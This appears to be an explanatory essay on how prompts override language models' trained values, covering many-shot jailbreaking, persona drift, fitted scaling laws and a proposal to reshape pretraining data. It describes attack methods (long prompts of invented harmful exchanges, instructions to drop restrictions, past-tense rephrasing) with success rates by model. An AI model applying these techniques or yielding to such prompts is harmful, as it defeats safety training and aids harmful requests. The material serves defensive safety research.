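# Shaping pretraining data statistics to limit in-context override of trained values

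## What does it mean for a prompt to override what a model was trained to value?

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could follow, and the software around it picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and on the prompt, which is the text the model has to continue. Usually the prompt doesn't push the model to act against its training, but it can. For example, a developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, and a user can then write a prompt so long or so strange that the model helps anyway.

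### Where the weights come from

Developers train a model in stages, of which pretraining is the first and largest. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token in a very large body of text (books, web pages, code, forum threads). After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. The resulting base model can continue a recipe, an argument or a villain's monologue. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare a base model to an author who has to work out the psychology of every character in the story.

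Next comes midtraining, a shorter stage that applies the same objective to selected documents, often mathematics, code and worked reasoning. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on sample conversations and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Most of the way an assistant typically behaves comes from post-training. The term "trained values" means the stable dispositions that training gives a model, such as refusing harmful requests or being honest, without implying anything about inner experience.

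The training stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose data and code are all public. The smaller of its two sizes was trained on about 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, 100 billion in midtraining and 50 billion of long documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training for the family at 45 billion tokens, which is under one percent of the total. Token counts show how much text a developer could alter before post-training starts, but they are a poor guide to influence, since the post-training tokens all bear on how the assistant should behave.

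After training, the model's weights are fixed and only the text in its context window changes. The context window is the span of tokens the model can process at once, including the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. Olmo 3's window holds about 65,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. A new conversation starts with a fresh window and the same weights.

### When the prompt and the weights disagree

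In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by examples or information in the prompt, with no change to the weights. For example, a model shown three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word alone, will probably supply the French. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways researchers measure this. Some measure how well a model does a particular task after a few examples. Others measure prediction error over a whole text, because a model that uses what it has already seen predicts later tokens more easily than early ones. The paper uses the second method, comparing the error at the 500th token with the error at the 50th. The two measures need not improve together, and a model could get much better at predicting the next word of a novel without its refusals becoming any easier to override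 with a prompt.

In-weights learning is learning that training stores in a model's weights, also called parameters. Knowledge stored this way is called parametric knowledge. Examples include the fact that Paris is the capital of France and the ordinary meaning of "mouse".

Suppose a user says that the word "letter" should be interpreted as "mouse", then asks the model to complete the sentence "The cat chased the tiny gray". Training makes "mouse" the likely completion, but the redefinition pushes the model toward "letter". *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) reports this kind of test on an open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with 870 ordered pairs of words. On average, the redefinition raised the probability of the redefined word from 0 to 59 percent and lowered that of the ordinary word from 18 to 2 percent. The prompt therefore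 overrode the trained preference, but adding one ordinary sentence like "The mouse eats crumbs", with no comment on the redefinition, switched the preference back to "mouse". The same kind of sentence had almost no effect when no redefinition came before it.

Older models often did the opposite. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. One winning entry redefined π as 462 and then asked for its first digit. In every series of models they tested, the largest model did worse than the smallest, apparently because it was more strongly inclined to use the usual value of π. Those models are long out of date, but McKenzie and colleagues' explanation is still clear. A model has two sources of information, its weights and its prompt, and a prompt can contradict the text that shaped the weights.

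Researchers who study factual questions call this a context-memory conflict, as in *Memory vs. Context?* (2026). A model's parametric preference is how often it answers from its weights in such a conflict. An in-context override is the corresponding event for values, in which the content of the prompt makes a model act against its trained values. The mouse example is harmless, and most people would want the model to follow the prompt. But the ability that lets a user temporarily redefine a word may be the same one that lets a user talk a model out of a refusal.

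### How a model copies a pattern

Part of the mechanism behind in-context learning is fairly well understood. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design in which components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more probable. This requires two heads in different layers. The first tags each token with the token before it, so "sat" carries the tag "cat". The induction head then looks for a token whose tag matches the current token and copies it.

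It is less certain how much of in-context learning this explains. Olsson and colleagues found causal evidence in small models, where knocking out induction heads sharply reduced in-context learning, but their evidence for large models was mostly correlational. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues later found heads that copy whole words or concepts instead of single tokens. They suspect that these heads matter more for in-context learning in general than the original kind. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with a rival candidate, function vector (FV) heads.

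The copying rule matters for values because it works on any tokens, so it doesn't distinguish a pattern of polite replies from a pattern of dangerous ones. Another of the contest tasks that McKenzie and colleagues collected shows how strongly models can follow a pattern. It asked for a sequence that alternates between A and B but ends unexpectedly, and nearly all the larger models kept alternating.

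### Two statistics of ordinary text

Burstiness is the tendency of an item to appear several times close together and then not for a long while. Altmann, Pierrehumbert and Motter (2009), in *Beyond word frequency*, give an example from an internet discussion group about evolution and creationism. The words "theory" and "also" were equally common there, each appearing about once in 820 words. "Also" was spread fairly evenly, while "theory" came in clumps, as one would expect when people argue about theories for a while and then move on.

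Altmann and colleagues measured this difference. They counted the words between one use of a term and the next, and found that the share of gaps longer than τ words follows e^(−aτ^β), where a depends on how common the term is. If a word fell at random, β would be 1, and smaller values mean more clumping. β was 0.85 for "also" and 0.46 for "theory". *Variation of word frequencies in Russian literary texts* (2015) reports that rare words tend to be even burstier. It explains that they are called bursty because a rare word that has occurred once in a document is likely to recur there more often than its average frequency would predict.

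A Zipfian distribution describes how common different items are, regardless of where they appear. A few items are very common and many are rare. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, "the" appears 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 times and "and" 28,852 times. The frequency of the word at rank k is roughly proportional to 1/k^s, where s is the Zipf exponent. At s = 0 every word is equally common, and higher values mean more skew. Natural languages have an exponent near 1, which would make "of" half as common as "the" and "and" a third as common. The actual count is close to that for "of" and higher for "and".

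*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) defines two other statistics that relate more directly to induction heads. Frequency is the share of tokens in a sequence that have already appeared in it. Reliability is the share of those repeats that are followed by the same token as before. If four tokens in a sequence of ten are repeats, and two of the four are followed by the same token as before, frequency is 0.4 and reliability is 0.5. These statistics might matter because an induction head is only useful in text where repeats are common and tend to continue as they did before.

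### Two ways a conversation can override training

Many-shot jailbreaking is a deliberate attack. A jailbreak is any prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and a shot is one worked example, usually a request with a reply. The attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then puts the real question at the end. A model that continues the pattern will answer it. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts with hundreds of shots, which fit only in the larger context windows that developers had recently introduced. Researchers summarise a model's susceptibility with the shot exponent, which measures how fast a behaviour becomes more likely as shots are added.

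Persona drift is a model's gradual movement, over a long conversation, away from the assistant character it was trained or told to keep. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, use the term for models that slip into harmful or bizarre behaviour uncharacteristic of their usual persona. Marks and colleagues give the underlying account, in which pretraining produces a model that can play many characters and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. The other characters remain, and cues in the conversation can bring them out. This requires no attacker and no examples of misconduct. The user may simply be lonely, or curious about what the model is.

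### The proposal

The idea that the statistics of pretraining data could limit such overrides is a short argument:

1. How strongly a model learns from context depends on statistics of its training data. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found this in small transformers that they trained on pairs of images and labels.
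2. Developers choose the training data. They already filter it, remove duplicates and repeat the documents they like best, so they could also change how bursty or how skewed it is. They could change its intra-document inconsistency too, which is the share of documents in which a later statement contradicts an earlier one.
3. Developers might therefore choose data that makes trained values less sensitive to context, while leaving users free to redefine a word or demonstrate a format.

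This proposal concerns how items recur in the training data and how consistently documents treat them, whatever the subject. A developer could combine it with a better-known suggestion, which Marks and colleagues favour, of changing what the text is about by adding stories about admirable AI systems.

No published experiment appears to test the whole argument from end to end. For it to work, three links have to hold.

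The statistics must have the claimed effect at scale. Results from image labels and small networks may not hold for models trained on trillions of tokens of text, and McKenzie and colleagues found several tasks on which a trend in small models reversed in larger ones. The effect may also depend on sequence length. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) reports that models see over 95 percent of their pretraining tokens in sequences of 8,192 tokens or fewer, with longer sequences confined to a small late stage. A prompt with hundreds of examples can easily exceed that length. Unless habits learned in short sequences carry over to very long ones, developers would have to do the shaping in the late stage, with far less data.

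Values must also behave like the items in the experiments. Each item is a picture with a correct label, which the model either recalls or reads from the context. A refusal is harder to define because it has to hold across endlessly varied requests. If the character picture is right, a prompt full of misbehaviour acts more as evidence about who is speaking than as a new label. The relevant statistic might then be how consistently people and characters behave within a document, rather than the burstiness of words. Making a model rely on its weights helps only if the weights favour the value in question, and a base model's weights encode villains as well as other characters.

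Finally, post-training must not undo the result. Much of it rewards models for following the prompt, which works against any resistance to context that pretraining built up. The contest results from McKenzie and colleagues suggest that post-training can either strengthen or weaken the prompt's influence relative to the weights. One task asked models to repeat a sentence with a small mistake left in. Larger models tended to correct the mistake, and the problem was worse in two series that developers had fine-tuned using human ratings, so in this case the weights' influence had grown relative to the prompt's. Another task hid a command inside text that the model only had to copy. Those same two series included the models that did worst, apparently because they had become more likely to obey whatever command came last.

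## How does the number of examples in a prompt affect a model's refusals?

A few examples of misbehaviour in a prompt have little effect on a model with ordinary safety training, but a few hundred can make it comply with many requests it would otherwise refuse. Anil and colleagues showed this in 2024 on five models then in wide use: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B. Prompts that long were new. They note that context windows held around 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, and that some held a million or more a year later.

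### The 2024 experiments

The team tested three kinds of behaviour. They asked the models for help with harmful topics, such as weapons or disinformation, and used a classifier to judge whether the models refused. They asked yes-or-no questions that probe for malign traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. They also asked innocent questions, including one about Cantonese opera, to see whether the models would reply with insults.

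Anil and colleagues say in summary that the attack on Claude 2.0 doesn't work at all with 5 shots and works consistently with 256. Their figures for harmful requests, which stop at 205 shots, show a more gradual rise. The table gives the percentage of requests that Claude 2.0 answered harmfully.

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
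| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 32 | 4 | 18 | 8 | 12 |
| 64 | 14 | 37 | 33 | 31 |
| 128 | 29 | 51 | 64 | 40 |
| 205 | 39 | 73 | 68 | 57 |

Fewer than 16 examples (shots) in a prompt have almost no effect on a model's refusals. Adding more weakens refusals, with no plateau even in the longest prompts tested, which ran to nearly 70,000 tokens. But Claude 2.0 still refused most violent or hateful requests at 205 shots, so it seems generous to say that many shots "consistently" overcome refusals of those requests.

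Insults came much sooner, with about 8 examples pushing the rate past 50 percent, although it took 256 to pass 90. On the psychopathy questions, around 128 examples were enough to bring all five models close to 100 percent. A model is presumably easier to sway on a yes-or-no question than on a request for detailed instructions, because it only has to pick the wrong word.

The variety of the examples mattered as well as their number. When the final request was for help with deception, examples drawn only from the discrimination category failed, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception itself. In most other categories, leaving out matching examples weakened the attack, but it still grew stronger with more examples. An attacker may therefore not need examples of the harm they want if the other examples are diverse enough.

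A separate part of the team repeated the work with its own code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. With 128 shots, the attack succeeded on 31 percent of the requests to Claude 2.0, compared with 2 percent for the best of the other methods. This check is useful because outsiders can't rerun most of the original experiments, which relied on Anthropic's private data and models. The paper gives no error bars.

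### A formula for the effect of each added example

Success rates are a blunt measure when a model almost always refuses, since 0 percent at 4 shots and 0 percent at 8 look the same. Anil and colleagues therefore looked at the probability the model assigned to a harmful answer, which can rise a great deal before the model ever produces one. They found that it follows a power law:

NLL = C n^(−α) + K

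Here n is the number of shots, and NLL (negative log-likelihood) is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the harmful answer, averaged over many questions. An NLL of 0 would mean the model was certain to give the harmful answer, 1 corresponds to a probability of about 37 percent, and 2.3 to about 10 percent. Lower values mean a more successful attack.

C sets how high the curve starts, since the NLL with one shot is C + K. Researchers call C the intercept because, when K is zero and both axes are logarithmic, the curve is a straight line whose starting height depends on C. The shot exponent α is the steepness of that line, or how quickly examples reduce the model's resistance. K is the floor that the NLL approaches as the attacker adds more examples.

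Suppose C is 10, α is 0.5 and K is 0. The NLL is then 10 divided by the square root of n, which reaches 1 at 100 shots. The table shows what happens if a developer changes only one of the three numbers. "Typical probability" is the probability that corresponds to the average NLL.

| Change | Shots needed for an NLL of 1 | Typical probability at 100 shots | Typical probability at 10,000 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
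| None | 100 | 37% | 90% |
| C doubled to 20 | 400 | 14% | 82% |
| α halved to 0.25 | 10,000 | 4% | 37% |
| K raised to 2.3 | Never | 4% | 9% |

When K is zero, reaching an NLL of 1 takes C^(1/α) shots. Doubling C multiplies that number by 2^(1/α), which is 4 in this example, while halving α squares the number of shots. Raising K instead caps the typical probability near 10 percent at any prompt length.

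This reading of K works best for one-word answers. For longer answers, the team summed the NLL of every token, so the total measures how improbable one exact wording is and can reach the hundreds. A floor in that total would partly reflect how many ways there are to phrase an answer, so it wouldn't show that the model was still reluctant.

The formula also fails at zero shots, where it gives an infinite NLL. An appendix to the paper proposes replacing n^(−α) with (1 + n/n_c)^(−α), where n_c is another fitted number. This version flattens out at both ends and fits small numbers of examples better, though an extra parameter usually improves a fit. Later researchers have proposed other forms, including a Bayesian one. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve for models that take images as well as text. The curve's inputs include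 the number of harmful examples, their share of the prompt and how many categories of harm they cover. After being fitted on some combinations of these inputs, the curve accurately predicted jailbreak success on held-out combinations.

### The same curve on harmless tasks

Anil and colleagues found evidence that many-shot jailbreaking reflects how models learn from examples in general, rather than a flaw peculiar to safety training, so developers may not be able to patch it without affecting other abilities. They gave the base model behind Claude 2.0 growing numbers of examples from six ordinary question-answering datasets, covering logic, trivia and common sense, and the NLL of the target answers again followed power laws. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) similarly fits a power law to the errors of video models. In one case, the error falls by 5.9 percent with each doubling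 of the examples, an exponent of about 0.09.

A shared curve doesn't prove a shared mechanism, since many processes produce power laws. The team offered a simple model of how a power law could arise, in which an attention head collects a summary from each example and averages them. As the number of examples n grows, the average stabilizes, and the gap between the expected success rate and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n. That gives an exponent of 1 and leaves open why real exponents differ. The team didn't test whether real models work this way. They warned that if the attack and ordinary in-context learning use the same circuits, it may be hard to block the attack without damaging in-context learning in general.

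The problem seems to get worse as models get larger. In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of harm and had larger exponents. But in the paper's appendix, which covers an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, a formula with the same exponent for all sizes fitted two harmless datasets well, and size changed only the floor. The same formula did not fit the psychopathy questions. Whether larger models learn faster from examples may therefore depend on the task and on the formula used.

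The gain from extra examples on harmless tasks also varies widely between models. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) reports that going from 8 to 512 examples improved accuracy by about 1.8 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini and 4.7 percent for GPT-5-mini. A model with additional pretraining for this purpose improved by over 15 percent. These are accuracies on prediction tasks, so they can't be converted into shot exponents for refusals. Still, they show that further pretraining can make a model much more responsive to examples, which gives some reason to ask whether it could also make one less responsive.

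### Safety training raised the intercept

The most important finding for the pretraining proposal is that post-training didn't lower the curve's exponent or significantly change K. Anil and colleagues measured the curve at several points during fine-tuning on sample replies and during reinforcement learning. Both raised the intercept, so harmful answers became less likely at any given number of shots.

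They then trained models specifically to resist the attack. They fine-tuned one model on harmless replies to prompts with up to 10 shots, including harmful ones, and tested it with up to 30. In another experiment, they added many-shot prompts to the reinforcement learning of a smaller Claude 2.0 model, where harmful replies would score badly. Both methods raised the intercept but left the exponent nearly unchanged.

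After enough fine-tuning, adding examples of good behaviour to the prompt no longer made good behaviour more likely, because the model had already learned those replies. Examples of bad behaviour still made bad behaviour more likely. Evidently, training a model to avoid a behaviour can fail to stop examples in the prompt from eliciting it.

The evidence for a constant exponent is fairly thin. A range of 1 to 30 shots is short for a claim about hundreds or thousands, and without error bars it's hard to tell whether the exponent stayed the same or changed slightly. A slight change could matter because the required number of shots is sensitive to α.

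A higher intercept still has some value. The longest prompts in the study used very roughly 300 tokens per example, so a window of a million tokens would hold about 3,000 examples. In the worked example, multiplying C by 5.5 would raise the required number of shots from 100 to just over 3,000, which is more than would fit. Anil and colleagues accept that this might be enough for a model with a limited window. But they worry that windows keep growing and that attackers can combine many-shot prompts with other jailbreaks, which lower the intercept again. To be a lasting fix, a change to the pretraining data would therefore have to reduce α or raise K.

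### Defences that change the prompt

A developer can also add text to the user's prompt without changing the model. Anil and colleagues tested two ways of doing this against prompts with 205 shots. Placing 20 examples of refusals at the start cut the attack's success rate only from 61 to 54 percent, while placing written warnings before and after the prompt cut it to 2 percent. They didn't measure how often the warnings made the model refuse legitimate requests.

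Later work suggests that the position of the added text may explain much of that difference. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, added a single refusal example to 32-shot attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The attacks succeeded 63.5 percent of the time without the example, 58 percent with it at the start of the prompt, 42.5 percent with it in the middle, and 4.2 percent with it at the end, after the harmful request. Scores on ordinary benchmarks barely changed, and refusals of harmless prompts in one test rose from 9.0 to 9.2 percent.

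One example at the end of a many-shot prompt can outweigh the 32 before it, so the prompt must suppress the trained refusal without erasing it from the weights.

Chen and colleagues also plotted the model's internal activations for a fixed harmful request on axes that separate harmful requests from harmless ones. As the number of shots rose from 1 through 2, 4 and 8 to 16, the request's position moved progressively from among the harmful requests to among the harmless ones. The researchers interpret this drift as a temporary version of fine-tuning on the harmful examples. The measured drift is more convincing than the theory, whose mathematics is only a first-order approximation. The key equation also averages over the examples, so it doesn't by itself explain why a larger number of similar examples should push the model further.

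Other defences have been less effective. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) found in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that fine-tuning and cleaning the input each helped incrementally.

### Is it the examples or the length?

Adding examples to a prompt usually also makes it longer. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two effects on eight open models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They filled the same length with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples and found that the attack's success rate depended mainly on the length. The number of examples mostly changed the length at which the attack weakened.

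Kim and colleagues then varied the content. Harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models. Ordinary essays and even meaningless filler could also work. The topic of the harmful examples made little difference, and mixing topics had no consistent advantage over using a single one, which contradicts the 2024 result. Kim and colleagues suggest that their use of public datasets may explain the disagreement, since the earlier team had generated examples with a model that lacked safety training.

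Taken at face value, these results would be a problem for the pretraining proposal. If filler reduces refusals as much as examples of misconduct do, the model isn't copying a pattern, so changing how readily it copies patterns wouldn't help.

But most of these prompts opened with a hostile instruction to drop the model's restrictions. With an ordinary instruction, the models largely resisted, though attacks succeeded somewhat more often near the maximum length. The experiments therefore mostly measure how well a model withstands an explicit order to misbehave as the prompt gets longer. The attack in the 2024 study didn't need such an order. Length alone also can't explain why, in that study, a prompt full of discrimination examples failed while a varied prompt with the same number of examples succeeded.

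Kim and colleagues also ran the attack on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, before post-training, and found that harmful examples worked better than harmless ones, as pattern copying would predict. After post-training, harmless examples worked better. Meta had reported using fine-tuning to defend Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks, so the model may have learned to recognise the usual form of the attack without becoming more robust to long prompts in general. This is a guess, but it would fit both studies' results.

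The same study raises a problem with using the power law to measure danger. On Llama-3.1-8B, the NLL fell steadily as the number of shots increased, but the success rate stayed close to zero over most of the range. The probability of a particular harmful text can increase many times over and still be too small to matter. The shot exponent measures how quickly a behaviour becomes more likely as shots are added, so assessing the danger also requires knowing how likely the behaviour was to begin with.

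Long prompts can make models less likely to refuse even when they contain no examples of misconduct. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports tests on 15 frontier models, which generally refused harmful requests that were stated outright. They refused less often when they had to infer the harmful aim from material scattered through the prompt, and longer prompts made this worse. Length can also reduce a model's general performance. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) describes agents whose prompts contained large amounts of padding. Their performance began to drop markedly at about 100,000 tokens and soon approached zero. Researchers who count only refusals could therefore conclude that a model was complying when it was confused.

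### Results on newer models

Published many-shot success rates are mostly much lower for more recent models than for Claude 2.0. Chen and colleagues report rates of about 10 percent on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 32 shots. With 256 shots, the rates were 10.7 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1 percent on DeepSeek-V3, and both had risen as the prompt grew. The small open models were more vulnerable, with rates peaking at 63.5 percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 39.5 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The paper gives inconsistent shot counts for those peaks, so the exact shape of its curves is uncertain. Comparisons with the 2024 results are also approximate because the requests and the judging differ.

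Many-shot prompts are no longer the most effective attack of this kind. On GPT-4o, a method that escalates gradually over several turns succeeded on 46 percent of the HarmBench requests and on every request in another set. Many-shot prompts succeeded on about 10 percent of each set.

Models that reason at length before answering seem harder to override, at least when the rules are clear. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini on arithmetic problems with many-shot prompts designed to make the model give a wrong answer. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but for an attack of any fixed length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model used more computation for reasoning. In some cases where the model was reasoning very little, slightly more reasoning helped the attack, apparently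 because the model needed it to work out the pattern it was meant to copy.

The results for harmful requests were less clear. The many-shot attack succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but up to 25 percent when the researchers put the requests in the past tense, and extra reasoning didn't obviously help. Zaremba and colleagues attributed this to ambiguity about whether the answers broke the rules, which is plausible. Many refusals also depend on judgement, whereas arithmetic has a right answer the model can return to. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that smaller open models also become more robust with more reasoning, but that the benefit reverses if an attacker can see the reasoning.

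All of these models are now well behind the frontier. Developers publish safety reports on newer ones, but the results may not be comparable. For example, Anthropic's 2026 summary for Claude Opus 5 covers single-turn and multi-turn requests, and describes the multi-turn behaviour as in line with Opus 4.8's. Such tests are useful for judging a product, but they don't give a shot exponent, which requires testing the same requests at many different numbers of shots.

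Two models with the same low success rate at one prompt length can have very different rates at longer ones. For example, two models might both have K at zero and a typical probability of 10 percent at 256 shots. At 4,096 shots, the probability will be about 56 percent for a model with an exponent of 0.5 and about 17 percent for one with an exponent of 0.1.

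## What would have to change in the model for many-shot override to stop growing?

Many-shot override would stop growing if each further example of misbehaviour gave the model less evidence about what comes next, and the evidence shrank fast enough to limit the total effect of any number of examples. Making misbehaviour less likely at the outset only delays the override. Both conclusions come from treating in-context learning as Bayesian inference, the standard mathematics for revising a belief as evidence arrives. Real models follow Bayesian inference only roughly, but it shows what a change to the pretraining data would have to achieve.

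### Each example as evidence

Marks and colleagues suggest predicting what a model will learn from a training example by asking what sort of character would give that reply to that prompt. They expect the Assistant to become more like that character. They use this to explain why a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may start to express a desire to harm people. Someone who plants vulnerabilities in code is more likely than most to be malicious.

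The same reasoning applies to a prompt. Someone who starts reading a transcript halfway through and finds an assistant explaining how to forge cheques and pick locks will expect it to answer the next question too. In Bayesian terms, the reader starts with prior odds that the assistant is a misbehaving one rather than an ordinary one. Each example multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, the probability of the example if the assistant is misbehaving divided by its probability if the assistant is ordinary. If every example has the same ratio r, the odds after n examples are the prior odds times r^n.

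If the prior odds are 1 to 10,000 and the ratio r is 1.5, the odds become even at 23 examples. The table shows the effect when a developer changes either value.

| Prior odds of misbehaviour | Likelihood ratio | Examples needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10,000 | 1.5 | 23 |
| 1 to 100 million | 1.5 | 46 |
| 1 to 10,000 | 1.1 | 97 |
| 1 to 10,000 | 1.01 | 926 |
| 1 to 10,000 | 1 | Never |

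If training makes misbehaviour 10,000 times less likely, the attacker therefore needs only 23 more examples. Cutting the ratio from 1.5 to 1.1 means they need another 74, and at a ratio of exactly 1 the attack never works.

A low ratio is hard to get without making the Assistant behave worse, because the less often the Assistant answers harmful requests, the more strongly each harmful reply suggests a different character. If a misbehaving character answers harmful requests 90 percent of the time, a ratio of 1.5 means that the ordinary Assistant answers them 60 percent of the time, which no developer would accept. If the Assistant answers only 0.1 percent of them, the ratio is 900, and two examples are enough to overturn odds of 10,000 to 1 against the misbehaving character.

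Models that keep their trained values through dozens or hundreds of examples must give each example much less weight than this ideal reader would, or start from much longer odds. Either way, the pretraining data would have to weaken the inference from what an assistant did earlier to what it will do next, because a developer can't lower the ratio by making good characters behave worse.

The character account may also be incomplete. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour it explains. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a summary of their essay, adds that longer and more intensive post-training might make future models less persona-like.

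### A Bayesian law and what tuning changed

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this idea into a formula that researchers can fit to real models. With the symbols adapted to the case of misbehaviour, the probability of another bad reply after n examples is:

p(n) = (ρ_B · P_B^(En+1) + ρ_A · P_A^(En+1)) / (ρ_B · P_B^(En) + ρ_A · P_A^(En))

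Here ρ_B and ρ_A are the prior probabilities of the bad character and the ordinary Assistant, and P_B and P_A are the probabilities that each would give the bad reply. E is the learning efficiency, which lets one example count as more or less than one unit of evidence. Each example multiplies the odds of the bad character over the Assistant by (P_B/P_A)^E, so p(n) rises from a weighted average of P_A and P_B towards P_B. The priors therefore determine how many examples it takes before p(n) starts to rise noticeably, P_B/P_A and E determine how fast it rises, and P_B is its upper limit.

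The derivation assumes that the examples are independent and identical, and that the next reply depends only on which character the model has inferred. None of these assumptions is strictly true of a real prompt.

Arora and colleagues first tested the law on synthetic data. They trained small transformers, with up to 114 million parameters, on sequences from five hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between unseen states and emit a symbol from each. The five sources were equally common in the training data, and the fitted priors were roughly equal, as expected. The team also fitted the law to the first 5 percent of each learning curve and used it to predict the rest. The typical error was 4.9 percent of the average probability, compared with 6.2 percent for the power law that Anil and colleagues had used.

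They then imitated safety training by favouring one source over the other four. In one set of runs, they used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce sample text, on the favoured source alone. The fitted prior shifted abruptly to that source after a certain amount of fine-tuning, and larger models needed more. Small amounts of fine-tuning changed the prior but left the model's knowledge of the other sources largely intact, so in-context examples could bring those sources back. Larger amounts also damaged that knowledge.

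In other runs they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of continuations to raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse. DPO affected the model's knowledge of every source, including the favoured one, and all the formulas fitted less well as training continued. Enough post-training can evidently change more than the prior, but in these runs it did so by damaging the model's knowledge.

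The comparison closest to real safety training used Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta tuned it as an assistant. Arora and colleagues gave both versions many-shot prompts for harmful requests and for three undesirable personas. Tuning had lowered the fitted prior for the unsafe behaviours, but with enough examples the posterior (the probability after seeing the examples) still approached its maximum. This agrees with the earlier finding that safety training raised the intercept of the power law and left its exponent nearly unchanged. The researchers suggest that developers may use too little computation on tuning, relative to pretraining, to change more than the prior. If so, that is a reason to intervene during pretraining.

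But the evidence that tuning changed only the prior is limited. Across seven tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the Bayesian law had an average error of 16.3 percent, the power law 16.8 percent and a logistic curve 16.0 percent. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. The prior and the ratio also can't be observed directly, and quite different values can produce similar curves. A version of the law with more free parameters fitted the full synthetic curves slightly better than the main version, but had the highest error of any formula, 18.2 percent, when predicting them from their first 5 percent. Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian.

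*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) describes another sign of this kind of updating. A model with an ordinary prompt initially assigned a lower probability to text generated in another persona's voice than the same model did when prompted to play that persona, but the gap narrowed as the text accumulated. The paper rightly offers the Bayesian reading as speculation, because the gap would also narrow if the model merely copied the persona's vocabulary.

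### Why behaviour can change suddenly

Steady evidence can produce a sudden change in behaviour. In the example with prior odds of 1 to 10,000 and a ratio of 1.5, the probability that the assistant is the misbehaving kind is about 1 percent after 12 examples, 53 percent after 23 and 99 percent after 34. The logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount with each example, but the probability follows an S-shaped curve, so a developer who stopped testing at 12 examples would see almost no misbehaviour.

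In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) found such curves in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model up to 128 yes-or-no questions with answers that matched one of five personas, including a psychopath and a moral nihilist, and measured the probability that its next answer would match too.

They combined this with activation steering, in which researchers add a fixed vector to a model's internal activations to encourage or discourage a behaviour. They made each vector by subtracting the average activations for one kind of answer from those for the opposite kind. Steering towards a persona moved the learning curve to the left, so the model needed fewer examples. Steering away from it moved the curve to the right. The researchers summarised both effects in one equation:

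log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−d)

Here m is the strength of the steering, b is the log of the prior odds, N is the number of examples, and a and γ are fitted constants. Steering acts like a change of prior, while the examples add evidence. The discount d makes the evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples. (The paper calls it α, but a larger d means slower accumulation, so it shouldn't be confused with the shot exponent.)

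The discount makes the prior more important. Suppose that the first example still multiplies the odds by 1.5, but that d is 0.5, so the log evidence grows with the square root of N. Reaching even odds then takes 516 examples from prior odds of 1 to 10,000, and 2,064 from 1 to 100 million. Squaring the prior odds quadruples the number of examples needed, whereas without the discount it only doubles the number. But the evidence still has no upper limit, so enough examples will always overcome the prior.

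The equation's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with held-out results across the five personas. It also predicted how many examples it would take for the persona's answer to become more likely than not. Llama-3.1-70B followed the same pattern but switched after only a few examples, so its larger size didn't make it more resistant.

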